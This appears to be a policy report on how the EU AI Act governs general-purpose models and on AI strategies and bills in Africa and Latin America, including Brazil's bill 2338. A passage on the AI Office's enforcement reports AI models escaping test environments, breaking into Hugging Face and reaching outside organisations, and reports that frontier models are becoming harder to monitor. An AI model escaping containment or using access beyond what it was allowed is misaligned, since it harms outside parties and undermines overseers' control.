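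| August 2, 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, for example in hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Providers of new models therefore had duties for a year before the Office could penalise breaches. The European Commission says that the Office used that year for technical talks with providers, and that it still prefers such talks now that it can impose fines.

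### Which models carry the extra duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video.

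The extra duties apply to systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as systemic-risk, for instance because of its abilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold.

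Compute is useful as a test because a company can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. But a developer with better methods can get the same abilities from less compute.

### What the provider of a systemic-risk model has to do

The Act states the main duties in a few lines, and the code of practice fills in the detail. For a company that follows the code, the process runs roughly as follows:

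1. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. For a planned training run, this can be months before release.
2. It writes a safety framework, which sets out how much of each risk it would accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level.
3. It evaluates the model for systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
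4. It brings in outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.
5. It reduces the risks, for example by filtering requests or releasing the model in stages. If too much risk remains, it does not release the model.
6. It protects the weights from theft by outsiders and by its own staff.
7. It sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for going ahead, normally by the day of release.
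8. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

For cyberattacks, a company might accept a model that helps an expert work faster but not one that can break into a well-defended network alone. It would test the model on simulated networks, add filters if the model did too well, test it again and report the results. The company chooses how much risk is acceptable and most of the tests.

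The AI Office does not license models. It learns early that a large model is coming, but it may not receive the full test results until release day. In the United States, by contrast, agencies may get access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer volunteers.

### The code of practice and who signed it

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice over about ten months, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants and separate workshops for model providers. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission (2026), the code explains the AI Act's requirements in more detail and makes compliance easier for providers of advanced models.

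Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Office in some other way that it does. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

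No Chinese company was on that list. The Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed and are following the code, but it does not name them. The absence of Chinese companies matters a good deal outside Europe, because the code has so far had the least influence on the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

### The partial exemption for open-source models

A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open license does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for firms that build on the model. If the provider is foreign, it also does not need a representative in the EU. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. These exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models.

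The Commission's July 2025 guidelines define "open" narrowly. A license does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or excludes companies with many users. The exemption is meant for models like DeepSeek's R1, which has an MIT license.

The reasoning is that documentation adds less when anyone can inspect the model. But people can inspect only the weights, not the training data or the developer's own tests. A start-up in Lima that builds on R1 could therefore get less documentation than one that builds on a closed model.

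### A worked example: adapting DeepSeek-V3

R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. DeepSeek published the two figures needed for a rough estimate of V3's training compute. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to improve it:

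6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a third of 10^25, so the law does not presume that V3 is a systemic-risk model. R1 would exceed the threshold only if its extra training had taken twice as much compute as V3, which is very unlikely. Yet R1 could compete with top American systems in January 2025. The compute test would not have covered the most important open-weight release of that year, and the Commission would have had to designate it on other grounds.

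Suppose a laboratory in Nairobi or Bogotá retrains DeepSeek's V3 on 10 billion tokens of local text and offers the result in the EU. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The laboratory's retraining used about 2.2 × 10^21 (6 operations × 37 billion active parameters × 10 billion tokens), roughly 1/500 of the threshold. The laboratory therefore does not become a model provider, and DeepSeek remains responsible for the underlying model.

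To reach the threshold, the laboratory would have to retrain the whole model on about 4.9 trillion tokens. V3's main training run took around 2.7 million chip-hours, so a third would be about 900,000 hours on similar chips. An average share of the Italian award in Nairobi was 11,500 hours, little more than 1% of that. A laboratory that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data, and it could use the exemption if it published the weights under an open license. It would face systemic-risk duties only if the total training compute, including DeepSeek's, passed 10^25 or the Commission designated the model.

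The laboratory may still have duties for the product it builds. Any chatbot it sells must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and from August 2028 the high-risk rules will apply to any medical device it sells.

The one-third rule protects small developers well but is a poor guide to danger, because someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny amount of retraining, far below the threshold. The guidelines call the rule indicative, and the underlying test is whether a change significantly alters the model's abilities or risks. The Commission could therefore still treat someone who removes safeguards as a provider, though it would first have to identify them.

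The same estimate is harder to make for newer models because developers do not always publish both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters in total, but the estimate depends on how many are active for each token. If it had trained on 30 trillion tokens, for example, it would pass 10^25 floating-point operations with about 56 billion active parameters.

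### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Before August, the Office relied largely on developers' goodwill for access to their models. When Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about cyberattacks, the company offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the European Parliament that complying with requests for such access would become mandatory in August.

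The Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then.

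Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, many of which had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none. If a company does not answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then impose a fine.

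Virkkunen did not name the companies. She later said that the first requests had gone to providers around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Those providers could include Chinese developers, though there is no public confirmation that any received a request.

The hardest case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organizations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The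 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

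The exemption should be harder to use for a model that customers already have. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, so its release date could matter a good deal. The Commission can also argue that an agent that breaks into another company's servers has caused harm outside the laboratory, whatever its developer was doing at the time.

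The duty to report incidents has the same weak point. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but might not require a report of a future one. OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. But according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

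On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Even if proceedings open in December, they will start about five months after the breach. Open-weight models have recently taken less time than that to catch up with closed ones.

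### Whether the Office has enough people and the right evidence

Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit. Stan counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Either number is small for a body that oversees every frontier developer selling in Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain to have at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030.

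The Commission has responded by recruiting more staff for the Office, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports. The Office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can formally alert it to a systemic risk. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on October 9 on loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves. The code also makes companies pay for some of the testing. These measures help, but the Office still needs its own staff to frame the questions for outside experts and act on the answers.

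More staff would also make it easier to check what companies report. Pour Demain and two other groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which would improve access, but the teams would still be checking each company against that company's own definitions.

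Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices that would disclose them without dictating them. If two companies both reported an "acceptable" cyber risk, a reader could see that one stopped testing after a week and the other after a month. Governments outside the EU could use such comparisons even without seeing the underlying results.

### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

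In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act before much of it had taken effect. The changes, known as the Digital Omnibus or AI Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Omnibus also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission had already opened an investigation into X over its Grok chatbot in January 2026, under a separate law, after manipulated sexual images appeared on X. Systems on the market before August 2026 got a shorter delay, until December 2, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according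 to the European Commission (2026).

The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models and the Office's powers over them in place. These were more important than the delayed rules for most African and Latin American users, who depend on foreign models. The delay matters more to African and Latin American companies that sell finished products, such as hiring software, to Europe.

The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard would tell an engineer how to measure it. A company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers. Without one, it has to guess or pay for legal advice, which is harder for a small firm than for Google. National authorities were not ready either. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member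 states had reportedly told the Commission which single contact point would handle market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

But people who face a faulty hiring or credit system have to wait 16 months longer for protection. Companies that prepared on time gain nothing from the delay, and those that lobbied for it have reason to ask for another. The Commission first proposed linking the new dates to when standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most high-risk systems. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but the rules could again take effect before the standards are ready.

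Work on the standards has been slow. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The first public consultation on a draft, covering how a company should manage quality, began only in October 2025. That month the two bodies adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

None of these are standards for testing frontier models. The code of practice serves as a substitute until a European standard for such testing exists. Whoever helps write that standard will influence what evaluators measure. CEN's members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, so Kenyan or Brazilian engineers have no vote there. They can best influence the standard through the International Organization for Standardization, whose texts the European bodies often adopt, but they would have to take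 part before Europe settled its version.

### The Brussels effect, tested on AI models

The Brussels effect can work through companies alone, because making one version of a product is often cheaper than making two. Bradford argues that this requires the EU to have a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving, and must find it impractical to make a separate version for Europe.

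Frontier models fit the last condition unusually well in some respects. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and normally serves the same weights to customers everywhere. If evaluators in Europe find that a model helps people build weapons and the developer retrains it, users in Accra get the safer model too. Better security also benefits people everywhere, since stolen weights are just as dangerous whichever country the thief is in.

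Other duties are easy to limit to Europe. A company can show a label only to European users, or apply a stricter filter to requests from Europe. It can also withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did in the EU in 2024 with its models that handle both images and text. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation.

The size of the EU's market gives it more influence over some developers than others. OpenAI or Google would lose a lot of revenue if they left a market of some 450 million people. A Chinese company that gives its model weights away and earns little in Europe has less to lose, and even if the EU successfully ordered it to withdraw a model, copies that people had already downloaded would remain.

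It is also hard to know how much companies would have done without the EU's rules. Several frontier developers promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024, more than a year before the EU's duties applied, and a California law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish theirs. The EU has added an authority that can demand evidence and punish companies that refuse. Better evidence of a Brussels effect would be a safeguard that a company changed because of the Office's questions and then used worldwide. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic might contain an example, but they are not public.

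Brazil's main AI bill and several others borrow from the EU's AI Act, but delays to the Act have made it less appealing as a model for other governments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a September New York Times article, which found that the Act, once hailed as a blueprint, had become a cautionary tale because of fears about competitiveness, postponed rules and a shortage of staff and money. This judgment fits the high-risk rules better than the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule.

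### What other countries gain and what they cannot see

A ministry in Ghana or Peru may get safer AI models because of EU testing, but it doesn't receive the testers' findings.

| What the EU rules produce | Does it help users elsewhere? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and the model report | Yes, if the company changes the model for everyone | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
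| Security measures | Yes, if they protect weights used worldwide | The AI Office, with little detail for anyone else |
| Incident reports | Only if a fix or a warning follows | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Yes, if the company shares it outside Europe | Firms that plan to build the model into their products |
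| Summary of training content | Yes | Anyone |

The code asks companies to publish a summary of their framework and model reports where this is necessary to reduce systemic risk, and lets them remove sensitive details. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full report on how testers got a model to explain a weapon would help others do the same, and companies would tell the Office less if competitors could read the reports. But the secrecy also covers findings that a health ministry could safely use, such as how often a model's safeguards failed in each language.

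The Act offers a way around this by allowing the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, if they have an agreement that protects it well enough. A country would need an authority that can keep the information confidential and specialists who can interpret it. Kenya would be a natural candidate because it already has an institute that works with the EU on joint tests.

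The results would still reflect European priorities, because the Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU's market. Bioweapons and large cyberattacks cross borders, so evaluations for them are useful anywhere. Evaluations are much less likely to cover mobile-money scams in East Africa, and the rules for general-purpose models don't require tests in Kiswahili or Quechua.

The Office's advisers are also mostly European. At least 80% of the Scientific Panel's experts come from the EU and closely associated countries such as Norway and Switzerland, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. By the nationalities the Commission lists, ten of the 60 experts come from elsewhere. One is Egyptian, one is Chinese and none are Latin American. This is reasonable for a body that enforces European law, but it makes the panel unlikely to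 discover how a model fails in African or Latin American cities.

Copying the whole system would not suit most of these countries. If the EU struggles with about 40 safety specialists, a country with five cannot run an AI Office, and a fine of 3% of turnover is little deterrent when a developer can leave the country's market without losing much. A small country can still borrow individual parts. When a ministry in Lima buys a service built on a closed model, it can ask the supplier for the documentation that European customers receive. The developer has already written it, so cost would be a weak reason to refuse.

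## 2023 to December 2026: the strategies and laws of African and Latin American governments

Most of the AI rules that African and Latin American governments have written since 2023 apply to uses of AI, not to the underlying models. Such a rule might require a hospital in São Paulo to have a doctor confirm every diagnosis, whereas a rule on models would require a developer such as OpenAI or Moonshot to test the model before the hospital could get it.

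Rules on how AI is used suit countries that depend on foreign models, because they apply to a user such as a hospital whichever model it runs, even an open-weight copy that the developer can't recall. But the hospital usually can't find or correct a fault in the model itself.

### The African Union's strategy

In July 2024 the African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy at a meeting in Ghana. Dozens of experts from across the continent had contributed to it. The strategy aims to build up infrastructure, skills and research, spread the benefits of AI, reduce its risks, and improve cooperation with industry and other regions. Okolo and Raji describe its four categories of risk:

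- Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and the water that data centers use.
- System-level risks include bias, discrimination and poor data protection in the systems people deploy.
- Structural risks include unemployment, gender inequality, disputes over intellectual property and unequal access to AI.
- Risks to African values include misinformation, damage to human rights and democracy, and the loss of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity.

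The African strategy sorts harms by kind, while the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are and attaches legal consequences to each level. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act, so its provider will have to document and test it. Under the African strategy, the same software could raise a system-level risk (bias) and a structural one (lost jobs), but neither classification creates any duty.

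The two schemes are compatible because a government could use the African categories to decide which harms matter and the European levels to decide how strict to be. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental category to Africa's experience of pollution, mostly by foreign mining and oil companies, which explains why a European list would be a poor substitute. None of the four categories specifically covers the dangerous abilities of frontier models, such as helping with cyberattacks.

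The strategy is not binding. Okolo and Raji call it guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument, which could take a long time. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it entered into force only in 2023, after the fifteenth member state ratified it.

National strategies have moved faster. By April 2025, according to the ITU, the African Union's technical assistance had enabled 22 of its 55 members to start drafting strategies in line with the continental one. Okolo and Raji count about 13 countries that had introduced a strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. Their list leaves out South Africa, which had published a policy framework a year earlier, so the total depends on what counts as a policy.

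### Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa

Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in April 2023, before the continental strategy existed. It covers skills, data, computing power and ethical guidelines, and gives the ICT ministry the leading role. South Africa's communications department published its framework in August 2024 as a step toward a full policy. Nigeria released a draft strategy the same month, and Kenya launched a strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025. All four documents direct the work of ministries and place no obligations on foreign developers.

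Kenya and Nigeria also have bills. On December 3, 2024, four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives. One of them, on controlling the use of AI, would require systems to respect privacy, safety, fairness and human rights, and would hold users and developers accountable for the consequences. It calls for risk assessments and includes penalties. But Okolo and Raji point out that it has no risk levels or technical specifications. A company could not tell from the text whether a chatbot needs the same assessment as a system that controls a power station, or which tests would meet the requirement.

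Kenya's 2023 bill would introduce licensing requirements and set up a society to promote ethical AI and robotics. Critics cited by Okolo and Raji consider it too narrow and hard to enforce, and fear that it could hold back innovation. Kenya joined the Network and helped test models while the bill was pending. A government therefore evidently doesn't need an AI law to take part in evaluations, though it would need some legal power to demand documents from an uncooperative developer.

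Data protection laws, which all four countries have, already provide some of that power whenever an AI system processes personal data. Competition and consumer law can help too. In July 2024 Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta $220 million over its handling of WhatsApp users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The case shows that an African regulator can penalize a large American company that has many local users, though it did not concern model safety. Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, is in a better position to do this than Rwanda.

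### Brazil's AI bill in Congress

Brazil has gone further than the other countries here in drafting requirements for AI models themselves. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced bill 2338 in May 2023, which a committee of jurists had spent a year preparing. The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, revised the text several times in 2024, and the Senate approved it on December 10. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, reports that the vote was symbolic, with no record of individual votes, and that three senators spoke against the bill, though some accounts call the vote unanimous.

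The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on March 17, 2025, according to the official record (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). A special committee of the Chamber, chaired by Luísa Canziani with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, planned hearings from June to September 2025 (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025).

The bill then stalled in the Chamber. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm TozziniFreire, reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had agreed with Ribeiro on a final opinion on May 19, 2026, and a vote on May 27. Neither happened, and on June 9 Motta said that deputies were still drafting the text and first needed an agreement with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. TozziniFreire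 blames political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the October elections. The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, according to Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, and deputies had not voted on it by the start of December.

The Senate's bill also faces a constitutional obstacle because it creates a national system of AI regulators, and under Brazilian law only the executive can propose new administrative structures. According to *Brazil’s AI Act*, a comparison with the EU's rules by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, the government therefore sent a companion bill in December 2025, which Congress has to combine with the main one. If the Chamber makes significant changes, the Senate must vote again.

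The current legislature ends on January 31, 2027. The Chamber's rules preserve bills from the Senate, but special committees end with the legislature. A new committee, perhaps with a new rapporteur, may therefore have to take over a text from 2024.

### What the bill asks of general-purpose models

The original version had little on general-purpose models. In the English text published as AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), every AI system had to undergo a preliminary risk assessment, and providers of general-purpose systems had to include the intended uses. During 2024 the Senate made this assessment voluntary for most systems but added a separate section on general-purpose and generative AI. Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*, the rapporteur's text of early December 2024, sets out how it would work:

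1. The developer assesses its system's likely level of risk, including any systemic risk.
2. If there is systemic risk, the developer has to meet further requirements before commercial release. It must describe the model, document the tests it ran and list the risks it could not remove.
3. It may train only on lawfully collected data and must publish a summary of that data. It must also try to limit energy use.
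4. It writes instructions clear enough for the companies that build on the model.
5. If it offers the model through a programming interface, it cooperates with those companies on reducing risks for as long as it supports the service.

These requirements also apply to models under free and open-source licenses. Some senators wanted to confine the duties to high-risk systems, but Gomes rejected their amendments because the text already limited the main duties to systemic risk.

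Much of this follows the EU's AI Act, including the idea of systemic risk, the training summary and the option to show compliance through a code of practice. But Brazil made several important changes.

| | EU AI Act | Brazil's bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model systemic | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models; presumed above 10^25 training operations | Potential harm with a significant impact on fundamental rights; no compute threshold |
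| Main duty | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report to the AI Office | Document tests and remaining risks before commercial release |
| Open models | Lighter documentation, except for systemic-risk models | Same duties if systemic; regulators can simplify the rules for open formats that are not high-risk |
| Copyright | Respect owners' opt-outs and publish a training summary | Publish a summary, respect objections and pay the owners |
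| Regulator of models | The AI Office | The data protection authority, together with sector regulators |

A model like DeepSeek-V3 falls well below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, but Brazil's broader definition could cover it if it threatened Brazilians' rights on a large scale, for instance through discrimination in public services. However, the company would make the first assessment itself, with no numerical threshold to check against, and might learn about harm to rights only after millions of people had used the model. Brazil's bill would need detailed regulations to make this definition workable.

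The wording on open-weight models could also cause disputes. The duties apply before a release "for commercial purposes", even under a free license. A company that gives away its weights to attract paying customers probably has a commercial purpose, but it could argue otherwise. If it has no office or sales in Brazil, the regulator would have few ways to penalize it.

Brazil could more easily regulate a Brazilian company that adapts the model. Under Gomes's text, anyone who substantially modifies an AI system or changes its purpose counts as a developer. Gomes refused to exempt companies that change only the purpose, because a new purpose can change the risk. A start-up that turned a general chatbot into a tool for approving loans could therefore take on a developer's duties without retraining the model. The EU has a similar rule for companies that repurpose a system for a high-risk use.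 For changes to the model itself, however, the main criterion in the Commission's guidelines is how much compute the company used.

This rule puts the burden on someone under the jurisdiction of Brazilian courts, but it may give the start-up duties it can't meet without information from the original developer. The bill requires companies in the supply chain to share information and provide technical access, but allows them to protect trade secrets.

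### What the Senate removed and what remains disputed

Shortly before the Senate vote, the bill lost Article 31, one of its rules on models. The article would have required developers of any generative AI system, even one without systemic risk, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to rights, the environment and access to information. Regulators could have demanded proof that they had done so in an administrative case. Brasil de Fato reports that Gomes deleted the article at the opposition's request, along with a passage that made risks to information and democracy a criterion for high-risk systems.

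In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, Zanatta and Rielli (2024) call the removal of Article 31 a substantial change, though they supported the bill as a whole. Their organization, Data Privacy Brasil, had helped draft the original. They also note that the Senate dropped rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments after pressure from industry.

Industry groups still consider the bill too strict. ABES, the Brazilian software association, called the text "even more prescriptive and restrictive" than the EU's and objected that it regulates the technology instead of its use, according to BNamericas. The comparison with the EU is hard to accept for frontier models, because the bill's section on general-purpose models, unlike the EU's code of practice, does not require outside evaluators, protection of the weights or a report to a regulator by release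 day. ABES itself proposed keeping general-purpose models within the law, along with high-risk and prohibited systems.

The complaint is stronger on copyright. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* explains that companies would have to pay for protected works they use to train commercial AI, a stricter approach than in the EU, Japan or the United States. Research institutions, libraries and schools would be exempt if they had lawful access to the works and no commercial purpose. Technology companies warn that developers would train their models abroad, which would undermine a government AI investment plan worth 23 billion reais ($4.1 billion). Artists and publishers reply that without a duty to pay, developers will profit from their work and give nothing back. A payment rule may protect Brazilian authors and still lead some developers to leave.

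### Brazilian regulators work with the laws they have

Brazil's Senate dropped the idea of one central AI regulator in mid-2024. Under its bill, the data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate existing bodies such as the central bank and the telecommunications and health regulators. This plan uses people who already know banks or medical devices, but none of these bodies specializes in frontier models. A committee of scientists would advise them.

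The ANPD has already intervened in model training under Brazil's data protection law. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, and it lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier to object to that use. Brazil changed how a frontier developer handled training data within two months, without an AI law. The order was about personal data, so it gave the ANPD no say over how Meta tested its models for dangerous abilities.

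In 2026 Brazil's data protection regulator, the ANPD, began supervising three companies in a regulatory sandbox, where firms test products under a regulator's oversight. According to TozziniFreire, one company works on security for AI agents, another on railway management and the third on a medical assistant that uses customized language models. The first cycle began in March, and the ANPD reported in July that the companies and their partner center at the University of São Paulo needed to communicate better. The sandbox runs until December 2026. It is small, but it gives the ANPD's staff practice examining real systems.

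Brazil's sector regulators have also set rules for AI. Since August 26, 2026, the medical council has prohibited AI systems from giving a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision directly to patients, and has left the final decision to the doctor. Its rules apply equally to a hospital that uses ChatGPT and one that runs DeepSeek on its own computers. In April 2025, the telecom regulator Anatel issued eight AI principles that operators must follow, including reliability and non-discrimination. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that a Chamber committee approved a separate consumer bill in June 2026, which would add audits for discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions.

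These measures don't replace the main bill's international provisions. Under the bill, the ANPD would represent Brazil in international AI bodies, and regulators could accredit foreign testing organizations and recognize assessments carried out abroad. If an approved institute in Singapore had tested a model in Portuguese, for example, a Brazilian regulator might accept the results without repeating the whole test. Until Congress passes a law, the EU's AI Office has no Brazilian counterpart with a clear mandate over AI models.

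### Chile, Peru and El Salvador

Chile's government sent Congress an AI bill in May 2024. Like the EU's AI Act, the bill sorts systems by risk, prohibits some uses and sets duties for high-risk systems. It follows the Act more closely on uses of AI than on frontier models. It relies heavily on companies to classify their own systems, and the country's new data protection agency would enforce it. The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

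Peru passed a short law in July 2023 to promote AI for economic and social development. A regulation of September 2025 added prohibited uses, duties for high-risk uses such as education and hiring, and deadlines that differ by sector. A digital government office under the prime minister oversees the framework. Because the framework is in force, a clinic in Lima has more definite obligations than one in São Paulo has under the stalled Brazilian bill. But Peru doesn't require the foreign company that built the clinic's model to evaluate the model.

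El Salvador's law of early 2025 is meant mainly to attract developers. It created a national AI agency, offers incentives to companies that register, and limits developers' liability when other people misuse their systems. The liability limit could suit a company that publishes open-weight models. But it also gives the company less reason to test for misuse before release, and an accident with such a model could happen in any country.

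The three countries are competing for investment as well as managing risk. A developer that disliked Brazil's copyright rules could train in El Salvador and still serve customers across the region online. Common rules would reduce this problem, but the region's governments have so far agreed only on declarations. Ministers and senior officials adopted one in Santiago in October 2023, with support from UNESCO and the development bank CAF, and others in Cartagena and Montevideo in 2024. The declarations call for ethical AI, shared skills and a stronger regional voice, but none is binding or sets a common test for models.

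### Models and data that the regions can bring to a partnership

Technical cooperation has produced more definite results. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence led development of Latam-GPT with universities and other institutions across Latin America, and presented the model in February 2026. The team further trained Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on text from the region to improve its coverage of local history, law and speech.

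Latam-GPT has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, so it needs about 140 gigabytes of memory and fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. A university can run it far more easily than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Latam-GPT is far from the frontier, and it inherits whatever faults and safeguards Llama had. Its main value to a partnership is the data and the engineers behind it. People who have collected and checked text from a dozen countries could also write evaluations in Spanish and Portuguese, two languages that the Network's multilingual and agentic exercises didn't cover.

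African researchers have concentrated more on data. Masakhane, a pan-African research community, has built datasets for translation and other tasks in dozens of African languages. African Next Voices, a project with teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. That is roughly $240 an hour, which a government could afford. Such data are especially useful for voice services for people who can't read.

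Publishing a dataset helps local start-ups but gives up some bargaining power, because a foreign developer can download the data and owe nothing in return. It also makes the data less useful as a test, since later models may have trained on them. A national institute could publish most of its recordings and keep a few hundred prompts private. Developers would then have a reason to ask the institute to test their models, because they couldn't prepare for those prompts.

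### Can the African Union influence global rules?

Spiniello argues that the African Union can influence global rules by agreeing on positions before negotiations reach their final stages. The argument draws on the AI strategy together with the convention on cybersecurity and data protection, a data policy framework and a declaration on freedom of expression. With these texts, a negotiator from a small ministry can bring definitions and priorities to the talks instead of reacting to someone else's draft.

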